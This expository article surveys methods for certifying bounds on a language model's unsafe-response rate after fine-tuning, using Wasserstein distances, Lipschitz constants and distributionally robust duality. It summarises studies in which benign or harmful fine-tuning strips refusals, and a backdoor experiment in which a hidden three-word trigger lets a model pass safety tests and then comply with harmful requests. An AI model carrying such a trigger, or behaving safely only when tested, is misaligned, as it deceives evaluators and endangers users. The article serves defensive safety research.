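# Certifying that a model's safety survives fine-tuning when the data shift is bounded

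## Background: fine-tuning, safety behaviour and the distance between data sets

Fine-tuning is the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specific data set. Companies use it to turn a general language model into a coding tool, a tutor or a customer-service assistant. It is well documented that fine-tuning can also make a model answer requests for help with crimes that it used to refuse, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One proposed remedy is a certificate, which is a proved upper limit on how often a model behaves unsafely, valid for every case in a stated set and under stated assumptions. One family of certificates covers all data distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance of an already tested distribution. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the examples in one data set have to move to turn it into another.

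### Fine-tuning and the unsafe rate

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. A typical fine-tuning example consists of a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions), a user message $u$ and a desired answer $a$. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote the training problem over $m$ such examples as a search for the change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights $\theta$ that minimises

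$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta+\Delta\theta).$$

Some developers let all the weights change (full fine-tuning). Others freeze them and train a small set of added weights, most often with LoRA. Either way, training makes the supplied answers more probable. The training objective has no separate term for safety, so if the data include no harmful requests, nothing in the objective preserves the model's refusals.

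To measure safety behaviour, researchers give the model harmful requests and have a judge, now usually another language model, mark each answer. The unsafe rate is the share of prompts from a stated distribution on which the judge marks the answer unsafe. Published studies differ in which prompts they use and which answers they count as unsafe. Qi and colleagues wrote 330 requests, thirty for each of eleven categories of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and they counted only answers that scored 5 as unsafe. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, used 288 requests from two public collections and sorted the answers into refusals, deflections, compliance and incoherent text. Their rate is the share of answers classed as compliance.

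Judges also disagree. The two that Cao and colleagues used agreed on whether an answer was compliant for 98.7% of answers after LoRA training but only 93.3% after full fine-tuning, and no human checked their verdicts. Any certificate about an unsafe rate therefore depends on the judge used to define that rate.

Some benchmarks replace the rate with a graded score. StrongREJECT, the most common in the fine-tuning literature cited below, gives each answer a number between 0 and 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An average of 0.35 could come from about a third of the answers being fully harmful or from a larger number of vague ones, so it does not mean that 35% of the answers were unsafe.

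### How much safety harmless data remove

Early evidence came in 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, both long since superseded, for a single pass over ordinary instruction data sets. These included Alpaca and Dolly, which both pair everyday requests with helpful answers. For Llama-2 they used Meta's recommended settings, so the results show what a developer following Meta's guidance would have got. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the unsafe rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% (one prompt out of 330) to 16.1% for Llama-2.

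The same group also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data meant to do damage. Ten explicitly harmful examples, at a cost of under 20 cents, raised its unsafe rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Another ten examples contained nothing explicitly harmful but taught the model to present itself as an absolutely obedient assistant. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them, yet after ten passes over them the model's unsafe rate was 87.3%. The size and visible content of a data set are therefore poor guides to the harm it can do.

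Three years later, newer open models still show the effect. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on harmless data, producing 138 versions, each trained for 200 steps. The unsafe rate rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 of them.

| Model and method | Harmless training data | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, provider's service | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | Qi and colleagues |
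| GPT-3.5 Turbo, provider's service | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, full | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, full | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | three instruction sets, nine runs | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | Cao and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | three instruction sets, nine runs | 0.7% | 53.5–84.4% | Cao and colleagues |
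| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | maths problems and medical exam questions, six runs | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% | Cao and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B, LoRA | three instruction sets, nine runs | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | Cao and colleagues |

The two groups used different prompts and judges, so comparing the upper and lower halves of the table can't show that newer models are more fragile. Comparisons within the lower half are fair, and there the effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the kind of data. Instruction-style data, in which a user asks for something and the assistant provides it, weakened refusals in most runs. Task-style data, such as school maths problems, mostly had little effect on refusals. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where maths problems raised the unsafe rate by 23 to 35 points.

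The random seed also affects how unsafe a fine-tuned model becomes. Cao and colleagues repeated every LoRA run with three seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Runs that shared a model and a data set differed in their final unsafe rate by a median of 5 points and at most 26. Qi and colleagues had found that higher learning rates and smaller batches also generally did more damage on identical data. A bound that depends only on the data must either be loose enough to cover all this variation or fix the training settings and treat the seed as random.

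Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, measured how harmful tampering can make a model. They subjected 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters to nine kinds of tampering, most of them fine-tuning on harmful data. For each fine-tuning attack, they searched over 40 combinations of training settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most a tenth. The worst attack on each model produced a StrongREJECT score above 0.74, even for the five models whose developers had hardened them in advance. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters did no better in preliminary runs.

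Two of the nine attacks used harmless data, 1,350 passages from a corpus of books. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct these two averaged 0.35, against 0.85 for the malicious attacks. A well-meaning developer would not search for the worst settings, so the search inflates the 0.35, though perhaps not by much. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports StrongREJECT scores for three models after one pass over Dolly at a single fixed setting, on a different list of prompts: 0.300 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.204 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.224 for Qwen2.5-32B.

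Much of this erosion probably goes unnoticed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers do not realise they are deploying a model with reduced safety.

### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes but tested neither. The model might forget its safety training as new training overwrites it, a familiar problem with neural networks. Or the model's tendency to be helpful, which instruction data reinforce, might outweigh its tendency to refuse.

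Cao and colleagues tested one form of the forgetting explanation. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in the original model, then applied it unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token (a word or word fragment) of the request, the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins. There, the models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation between the two classes, while the others kept 87%.

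So the fine-tuned models still represent a request as harmful, even though they refuse less. The result is somewhat weaker on requests from sources not used to train the probe, where the models with weakened refusals kept 84% of the separation at the request itself. The experiment also did not establish that the change before the answer causes the compliance.

Other researchers have looked for the cause in the data or in the geometry of the weights. Cao and colleagues list studies that tie the damage to examples resembling harmful ones, to statistical outliers, and to the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the data used for safety training. These data-based explanations matter for certification. A certificate built on distance guarantees that a small shift in the data can do only limited harm, but it is useful only if the chosen distance is large where the harm is large. A general-purpose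 distance may not place Alpaca farther from a safe reference than a set of maths problems.

### What a test score leaves out

Qi and colleagues showed that testing a fine-tuned model can give a misleading picture of its safety. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, with three "magic words" added to each request, and 100 examples of ordinary refusals. On the standard 330 prompts, the resulting model looked nearly as safe as the original, with an unsafe rate of 4.2%. When they appended the three words to the same prompts, the rate was 63.3%.

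This was a deliberate trick, but the limitation is general. A test score is one model's average over the tested prompts. It gives no information about other prompts unless we assume they resemble the tested ones, and none about a later fine-tuning run on slightly different data. A certificate makes the assumption of resemblance explicit and uses it to derive a limit that also covers untested cases, as long as they fall within the stated set.

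The proof that gives that coverage may need assumptions that nobody can check on a real language model, and its limit may be so high that it rules nothing out. Such a certificate, for example one of "at most 100% unsafe", is true but useless and is usually called vacuous.

### Measuring the distance between two data sets

Measuring how close new data are to old data requires a distance between individual examples, called the ground metric. Texts have no built-in distance, so the usual workaround is to use a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. The ground metric could then be the straight-line distance between two embeddings, though there are many other candidates.

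Next, treat each data set as a distribution. With $n$ examples, each carries a mass of $1/n$. A transport plan is a table whose entry $\pi_{ij}$ is the amount of mass that moves from example $x_i$ in the first data set to example $y_j$ in the second. Its rows have to add up to the masses in the first data set and its columns to those in the second, so that no mass appears or vanishes. Writing $d$ for the ground metric, the Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is

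$$W_p = \Big(\min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j} \pi_{ij}\, d(x_i,y_j)^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains the formula as the least effort needed to turn one pile of dirt into another of the same size. The French mathematician Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form in the twentieth century.

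Three orders matter for certificates. $W_1$ is the smallest average distance that mass can move, taken over all transport plans. $W_2$ is the smallest root mean square distance, which gives long moves more weight. $W_\infty$ is the smallest possible length of the longest single move.

An example on a line shows the difference. One distribution has a mass of one third at each of 0, 1 and 2, and the other has the same masses at 0, 1 and 5. The best plan leaves the masses at 0 and 1 where they are and moves the mass at 2 to 5, a distance of 3.

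- $W_1 = (0+0+3)/3 = 1$
- $W_2 = \sqrt{(0+0+9)/3} = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$
- $W_\infty = 3$

A worse plan would send the mass at 1 to 5 and the mass at 2 to 1. Its moves are 0, 4 and 1, with an average of 1.67, a root mean square of 2.38 and a maximum of 4. On a line, keeping the masses in order is always optimal. Higher dimensions have no such shortcut, but for two data sets of equal size the best plan is a one-to-one pairing. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, finds this pairing in time that grows with the cube of the number of examples, so ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long.

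If the data sets are instead 0, 1, 2 and 1, 2, 3, every point moves by 1 and all three distances equal 1. $W_1$ is therefore the same whether all the data shifts slightly or two thirds of it does not move and the rest moves a long way. If 1% of a fine-tuning set consists of foreign examples at a distance of 100 from anything in the reference data, and the rest is unchanged, the shift is only 1 in $W_1$, but 10 in $W_2$ and 100 in $W_\infty$. A certificate for all data within $W_1 \le 1$ therefore has to allow for a few foreign examples, which makes it harder to prove but more useful once proved. A certificate for $W_\infty \le 1$ covers small changes to every example but no foreign ones.

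Three other ways to compare distributions appear often in the literature on certificates. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. The Hellinger distance is the straight-line distance between the square roots of the two sets of probabilities, divided by $\sqrt{2}$.

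Total variation, the Hellinger distance and the KL divergence compare probabilities and ignore how far apart the examples lie. For equal masses at 0, 1, 2 and at 0, 1, 5, total variation is one third, the Hellinger distance is 0.58 and the KL divergence is infinite, because each distribution puts mass where the other has none. Replacing the 5 with 2.01 or 500 changes none of these values, but $W_1$ is 0.003 in the first case and 166 in the second. This matters for text because two fine-tuning sets rarely share any identical examples, so total variation between them is usually 1, its maximum, whether the second set paraphrases the first or is unrelated to it.

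### From a distance to a limit on the unsafe rate

A certificate's ambiguity set is the set of distributions it must cover. Here it is a ball centred on a reference distribution, containing every distribution whose Wasserstein distance from the reference is at most the ball's radius, usually written $\varepsilon$.

Turning a radius into a limit on behaviour takes one more ingredient. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a function is the greatest change in its output per unit of change in its input, or the slope of the steepest line between any two points on its graph. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that a fixed model gives an unsafe answer to prompt $x$. If a piece of mass moves from $x$ to $y$, then $f$ changes by at most $L \cdot d(x,y)$. Add this up over the best transport plan, and the average of $f$ can change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two distributions:

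$$\text{unsafe rate anywhere in the ball} \;\le\; \text{unsafe rate at the reference} + L\varepsilon.$$

Kuhn and colleagues derive the same inequality from a duality theorem, which rewrites the search over transport plans as a search over functions.

The certified limit depends heavily on $L$, as an example with invented numbers shows. With a reference rate of 2%, a radius of 1 in $W_1$ and a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, the limit is 12%, which might satisfy a regulator. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, it is 102%, which is vacuous because a rate cannot exceed 100%. $L$ can easily be large. If two prompts are 0.01 apart, and the model always answers one safely and the other unsafely, then $L$ is at least 100.

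The inequality is the simplest certificate of its kind, and it treats the model as given. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) goes a step further and chooses the model too, or any other decision, by its worst expected loss over the ambiguity set. In symbols, with $\ell$ for the loss, $B_\varepsilon$ for the ball and $\theta$ now standing for whatever is up for choice,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in B_\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta, x)].$$

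The inner maximum is the worst case for one fixed choice, and a certificate is any proved upper limit on it.

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Early ambiguity sets likewise contained every distribution with a given mean and variance, many of them implausible. Balls around a reference distribution came later and have the advantage of an adjustable radius. At radius zero, the worst case is the expected loss under the reference distribution. Increasing the radius covers more possible shifts but raises the limit on the expected loss.

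## Stating exactly what the certificate covers

Three things can change between testing a model and using it: the fine-tuning data, the weights trained on that data, and the prompts users send. A certificate has to specify which may vary and by how much. A proof that covers changed prompts does not automatically cover changed data, even though the inequalities for the two cases can look alike.

Suppose a company fine-tuned a chat model on 5,000 customer-support dialogues last quarter. This is its reference run. It tested the resulting model on 330 harmful requests, drawn at random from a larger pool, and found 7 unsafe answers, a rate of about 2%. The company now repeats the fine-tuning with 5,000 newer dialogues and wants to know how high the new model's unsafe rate could be.

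### The three claims

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives an unsafe answer to prompt $x$. The unsafe rate $R_\theta(Q)$ is the average of $f_\theta$ over a prompt distribution $Q$. The company's test prompts have distribution $P$, and last quarter's data set is $D_0$. The training recipe $A$ produces weights $A(D)$ when trained on data set $D$. The certified limit is $c$.

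The prompt claim, (a), fixes the weights and lets the prompts vary:

$$\text{(a)}\quad \text{for all } Q \text{ with } W(Q,P)\le\varepsilon:\quad R_\theta(Q)\le c.$$

The certificate would assure the company that last quarter's model stays at or below $c$ if, for example, users word their harmful requests a little differently from the test, but it does not cover the new model. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) define their certificate in this form in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, with Hellinger distance in place of $W$. They call the guarantee pointwise because it holds for one particular model, not a whole class. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (2015) has a version for Wasserstein balls, which gives the largest share of mistakes that one fitted classifier can make on any distribution in the ball. Like that share of mistakes, an unsafe rate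 is a share of yes-or-no outcomes.

The data claim, (b), fixes the prompts and the recipe and lets the fine-tuning set vary:

$$\text{(b)}\quad \text{for all } D \text{ with } W(D,D_0)\le\varepsilon:\quad R_{A(D)}(P)\le c.$$

The company wants a guarantee that if the new dialogues lie within $\varepsilon$ of the old ones and it trains in the same way, the new model's unsafe rate on the test distribution will be at most $c$. It can check the distance between the dialogues before training.

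In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) prove claims of this type for language models, but their ball contains every data set that differs from the original in at most a given number of examples. They split the data into separate shards, train one model on each, and have the models vote on every token. With 50,000 examples of tool use and 500 shards, an adversary would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5%, to force a wrong tool call in the median test case. Our company replaces all 5,000 dialogues every quarter, so the new data set would fall outside any such ball however closely it resembled the old one, whereas a Wasserstein ball could include it.

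The weight claim, (c), covers every setting of the weights in a region $T$:

$$\text{(c)}\quad \text{for all } \theta\in T:\quad R_\theta(P)\le c.$$

The company could then train on any data by any method, as long as the final weights lay in $T$. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the region is a ball of radius $r$ around the aligned model's weights. Within it, the "safety gap", a loss measured on safety data, exceeds its starting value by at most $L_s r$, where $L_s$ is a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. Chen and colleagues assume that $L_s$ exists but do not compute it, so their theorem shows how the limit depends on $r$ but does not give the company a numerical value for it.

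The weight claim implies the data claim if every data set in the ball leads training to weights inside $T$. One can prove this, as *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) does by bounding all the weights that training can reach when an adversary alters a limited number of examples. Or one can force it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, take the second route and define a "δ-safe update mechanism" as a procedure $M$ that satisfies

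$$\text{for all } D':\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\phi(\theta+M(\theta,D'),\,x,\,y)\big]\le\delta.$$

Here $M$ takes the current weights and a new data set and returns a change in the weights, while $\phi$ scores behaviour (lower is better). If $\phi$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 otherwise, this is the data claim with an unlimited radius. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues satisfy it by moving the weights back into a certified region, which they call a locally invariant domain, after each update.

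Because $D'$ may be empty, the definition requires the starting model to meet the limit already. A mechanism that ignores the data and changes nothing also counts as perfectly safe, so the definition does not guarantee that the support bot will learn anything about support. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) addresses this gap with a separate, optional condition called trainability, which requires that harmless data still improve the protected model in about as many steps as it would an unprotected one.

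Claims (b) and (c) hold only for the prompt distribution $P$. A certificate of "at most 5%" on the standard prompts would have held even for the "magic words" model that Qi and colleagues trained. A certificate that covers new data and new prompts together would have to bound $R_{A(D)}(Q)$ for all $D$ near $D_0$ and all $Q$ near $P$.

### Why the standard Wasserstein certificate proves only the prompt claim

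The standard certificate adds $L\varepsilon$ to the unsafe rate at the reference. It compares two averages of the same function $f_\theta$, so Kuhn and colleagues state the theorem for "any fixed loss function".

Fine-tuning replaces that function. Write $\theta_0$ for last quarter's weights and $\theta_1$ for the new ones. The change in the unsafe rate then splits into two parts:

$$R_{\theta_1}(Q)-R_{\theta_0}(P)=\big[R_{\theta_1}(Q)-R_{\theta_1}(P)\big]+\big[R_{\theta_1}(P)-R_{\theta_0}(P)\big].$$

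The standard argument bounds the first bracketed term, but the bound depends on the new model's Lipschitz constant, which nobody knows before training. The argument does not bound the second term, which compares two different models on the same prompts.

The second bracket can be very large. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 ordinary Alpaca examples, as many as our company has dialogues. They tested the model before and after with the same harmful prompts and the same judge. Full fine-tuning raised the unsafe rate from 6.2% to 71.2%. The prompt distribution did not change, so a certificate with a radius of zero would have covered it. The certificate's limit of 6.2% would have held for the original model, but the fine-tuned model's unsafe rate was 65 points higher.

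Drawing the ball around the fine-tuning data instead would still give a result about a fixed model. The company could embed its dialogues, measure the distance between the two quarters and apply the same inequality. That might bound the training loss of last quarter's model on the new dialogues, or the share of new customers' messages that last quarter's model would answer unsafely. It would not bound the rate at which the new model complies with harmful requests.

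To prove the data claim, one has to treat the unsafe rate as a function of the entire data set, $g(D)=R_{A(D)}(P)$, and bound how fast it changes:

$$g(D)\le g(D_0)+K\,W(D,D_0).$$

$K$ measures how much the outcome of the whole training process changes when its data changes. Knowing $L$ does not help to find $K$, because $L$ measures how much one finished model's output changes when its prompt changes. This inequality looks just like the standard one, which probably makes the two constants easier to confuse.

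Distributionally robust training does not remove the problem. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as a game in which the decision-maker first picks a loss function, and an imaginary adversary called "nature" then picks the worst distribution in the ball. Fine-tuning reverses this order, because the data come first and the weights depend on them. A robustly trained model therefore keeps its guarantee only until it is trained again.

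Some Wasserstein bounds hold for all weights $\theta$ at once, including the duality formula that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) use in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. But the formula's right-hand side depends on $\theta$, so the limit changes when the weights do. The company could recompute the limit only once it had the new model.

A certificate for prompts can survive fine-tuning if its limit depends on nothing that fine-tuning changes. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, whose opening example is a customer-support bot, built such a system. The main model proposes an answer. A second "guide" model, trained only on text from the bot's subject area, also assigns the answer a probability. The system rejects the answer if the main model's probability exceeds the guide's by more than a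 set factor per token, and it abstains after $T$ rejections. For every possible prompt, the probability of a given answer $y$ with $N$ tokens is then at most

$$2^{kN}\cdot T\cdot G(y),$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide's probability and $k$ sets the threshold. The main model does not appear in the formula. The company could retrain it every quarter and keep the limit, as long as it left the guide, $k$ and $T$ alone.

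The bound does not limit the unsafe rate, though. It applies to each unwanted answer separately, and Emde and colleagues do not sum it over all unwanted answers because there are far too many to list. In addition, the bound is meant for off-topic answers, and a harmful answer can be on topic.

### Who needs a promise in advance

After training, our company can re-test by running the new model on a fresh sample of harmful requests. This gives it a limit for the model it will deploy, without any assumption about how far the data moved. A certificate in advance would save it at most the cost of a failed run.

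The case for a data claim is stronger for a provider that runs thousands of fine-tuning jobs for customers. The provider holds every resulting model and could test each one, but a valid data claim would let it accept or refuse a data set before fine-tuning on it. The provider also controls the recipe, as the claim requires. If it lets customers choose the settings, the claim has to cover every setting they can choose.

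A publisher of open weights has no such choice, because it never sees the models that others fine-tune from its weights. It also cannot fix the training recipe. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which considers both fine-tuning services and open weights, the attacker controls the training settings and has a given training budget. A data claim that covers only one recipe is of little use against such an attacker. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* defines "strong resistance" as harm staying within a limit at every step of training on a specified harmful data set, however long the training lasts.

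The weight claim holds for any fine-tuning recipe, but the publisher cannot force anyone to stay inside the region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the claim could support terms of use. That would help an honest developer stay within the region but would not stop a dishonest one from leaving it. They also point to regulated fields. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has outlined rules that allow pre-planned updates to a model only if the developer can show in advance that the updates are safe. Re-testing is also sometimes impractical because it costs too much, takes too long or needs data that are no longer available.

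### The inputs behind every claim

The limit $c$ is meaningful only once the certificate's author has fixed the judge, the prompts, the training recipe and the confidence level. Published definitions differ widely in these choices.

| Work | Claim | What counts as bad | Prompts | Training recipe | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weber and colleagues | (a) | any loss with a known maximum | all distributions within a Hellinger distance of the tested one | none; the model is fixed | chosen by the user |
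| Emde and colleagues | (a), with no limit on the shift | off-topic answers, represented by a finite sample | every possible prompt | any for the main model; the guide stays fixed | none for the sampled answers |
| Ghitu and Wicker | (b) | a listed harmful token or phrase | each test prompt separately | one model per shard, then a vote | none for the tested prompts |
| Chen and colleagues | (c) | average loss on safety data | the original safety distribution | lowest task loss within a set distance of the starting weights | none |
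| Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues | (c), and through it (b) for all data | any score with known bounds | one fixed distribution | any, followed by a move back into the region | chosen by the user |

The unsafe rate depends on the judge, and Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini. If our company changed its judge between quarters, the old 2% and the new limit would refer to different quantities. Checking outputs for a listed phrase requires no judge, but it misses harmful paraphrases. The safety gap of Chen and colleagues is not a rate, and they measured it on Orca, a general instruction data set, rather than on harmful requests.

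The company has to decide what its 330 requests represent. If they are the whole distribution $P$, there is no sampling error, but at radius zero the certificate covers only those 330 requests. If they stand for a larger pool, they must be independent random draws from it, which, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note, rules out hand-picking. Under either choice, the certificate doesn't measure how often real customers will get unsafe answers, because most customers never send a harmful request.

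The recipe includes the method, the settings, the starting weights and how the random seed is handled. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same 5,000 Alpaca examples with both methods and measured 71.2% after full fine-tuning and 44.8% after LoRA. Qwen2.5-7B started at 7.3% and rose to 57.9% with full fine-tuning and 9.1% with LoRA.

The recipe also has to fix the amount of training, because the Wasserstein distance doesn't depend on the size of a data set. If the company copied each dialogue fifty times, the distance from the original set would be zero, but one pass over the data would take fifty times as many steps. With LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B reached 2.4% after training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after training on 5,000.

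The company needs a confidence level because it knows $P$ only through a sample. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) uses "certificate" for the upper limit itself and "reliability" for the probability, over repeated draws of the sample, that the limit holds. A reliability of 95% therefore means that the limit holds for 95% of samples, not for 95% of the distributions in the ball.

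Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues derive a correction for scores between 0 and 1 from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent draws. With $N$ prompts and confidence $1-\beta$, the correction is $\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2N)}$. For 330 prompts and 95% confidence, it is 6.7 percentage points. Adding this to last quarter's 2% gives an upper limit of about 9%.

That correction covers one model at a time. A provider that applied it separately to 1,000 jobs could expect up to 50 false limits. Claims (b) and (c) are "for all" claims, so a single sample of prompts must serve for every model at once. For a region of weights, the developer can achieve this by taking the worst score on each prompt over the whole region, averaging those scores and adding the correction. The developer must fix the region before drawing the prompts.

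## Computing the worst-case unsafe rate for a fixed model

For a model with fixed weights, the highest unsafe rate over a Wasserstein ball of prompt distributions has an exact formula. The formula covers only the prompt claim (a), because it takes as given the function $f(x)$, the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ unsafely. It can be derived in a few lines but is hard to evaluate for a neural network, because one term requires searching every possible prompt. Practical methods replace that search with an easier computation.

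### Reducing the search to one number

Last quarter's test prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ each carry a mass of $1/N$ and together form the reference distribution $P$. The company wants to know

$$\sup_{Q:\ W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[f(z)],$$

where sup, the supremum, is the smallest number that no value in the set exceeds. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn turn this search over distributions into a search over a single number $\lambda$. They work with $p=1$, but the steps are the same for any finite order.

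1. **Split the new distribution by origin.** A transport plan from $P$ to $Q$ sends the mass of each $x_i$ to new prompts according to some distribution $Q_i$, and $Q$ is the average of the $Q_i$. The limit on the Wasserstein distance becomes a budget for the whole plan:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_i}\big[d(x_i,z)^p\big]\le\varepsilon^p.$$

2. **Put a price on the budget.** Pick any $\lambda\ge0$. A plan within the budget leaves an unspent amount of zero or more, so adding $\lambda$ times that amount to the unsafe rate cannot lower it:

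$$\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}[f(z)]\ \le\ \lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_i\mathbb{E}_{Q_i}\big[f(z)-\lambda\,d(x_i,z)^p\big].$$

3. **Drop the budget.** On the right-hand side, the price now does the work of the constraint, so one can treat each test prompt separately. An average never exceeds the supremum of the values averaged, so each expectation is at most $\sup_z\,[f(z)-\lambda\,d(x_i,z)^p]$.

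4. **Choose the best price.** The bound holds for every $\lambda$, so it holds for the $\lambda$ that makes it smallest.

These steps show that the left-hand side below is at most the right-hand side. Under mild conditions the two are equal:

$$\sup_{W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \sup_z\big[f(z)-\lambda\,d(x_i,z)^p\big]\Big\}.$$

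The right-hand side is the dual problem. A certificate needs only the inequality, which holds under very weak conditions on $f$. Every $\lambda$ gives a valid upper bound, though a poor choice gives a loose one. When equality holds, the best $\lambda$ gives the exact worst-case unsafe rate.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give a short reason for the equality. Let $V(b)$ be the highest unsafe rate that a plan can reach with budget $b=\varepsilon^p$. Mixing two plans half and half averages their costs and their unsafe rates, so $V$ is concave, meaning it never bends upwards. A concave curve lies below all its tangents and touches one at each point, so $V(b)$ is the smallest value that any tangent takes at $b$. In the dual problem, $\lambda$ is the slope of a tangent and the average of the suprema is its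 intercept on the vertical axis.

Published proofs of equality assume different conditions. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn assume a finite sample as the reference, inputs from a closed convex set and a loss that is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. A neural network's unsafe probability is unlikely to have that form. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, allow any reference distribution and far more general spaces and costs. They require the loss to have a finite average under the reference and to be upper semicontinuous, meaning that its value at a point is never below the values it approaches nearby. A few days later, Gao and Kleywegt (2016) published a very similar theorem in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* for costs of the form $d^p$ with any $p\ge1$. Zhang and colleagues need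 only a technical measurability condition.

These conditions are mostly easy to satisfy for language models. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, so the set of possible prompts is finite, and any function on a finite set of distinct points is continuous. However, Blanchet and Murthy require the cost to be zero only between identical points. A cost based on embeddings can violate this, because an embedding can map two different texts to the same point. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues does not have this requirement.

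### How an adversary would spend the budget

Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so that $f$ is either 0 or 1. Let $A$ be the set of prompts that get unsafe answers, and $d(x,A)$ the distance from $x$ to the nearest of them. Blanchet and Murthy show that the inner search then has a simple answer:

$$\sup_z\big[f(z)-\lambda\,d(x,z)^p\big]=\max\big(0,\;1-\lambda\,d(x,A)^p\big).$$

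The adversary can leave a safe prompt $x$ where it is, which gains nothing, or move it to the nearest unsafe prompt, which gains 1 but incurs a penalty of $\lambda\,d(x,A)^p$. Moving is worthwhile only if $d(x,A)^p$ is below $1/\lambda$. The adversary therefore moves the safe prompts closest to the unsafe set $A$ first and continues until the budget runs out.

In a hypothetical example for $W_1$, 1% of prompts already get an unsafe answer, 5% lie at a distance of 0.1 from the unsafe set, and the remaining 94% lie at 0.5.

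| Share of prompts | Distance to the unsafe set | Cost of moving the whole group | $\max(0,\,1-2d)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
| 94% | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0 |

With a radius of 0.02, moving the whole 5% group uses 0.005 of the budget and leaves 0.015. Moving more mass uses 0.5 per unit, so the remaining 0.015 is enough to move another 3%, and the worst-case unsafe rate is $1+5+3=9\%$. With a radius of 0.1, the remaining budget is 0.095, which is enough to move another 19%, and the worst-case rate is $1+5+19=25\%$.

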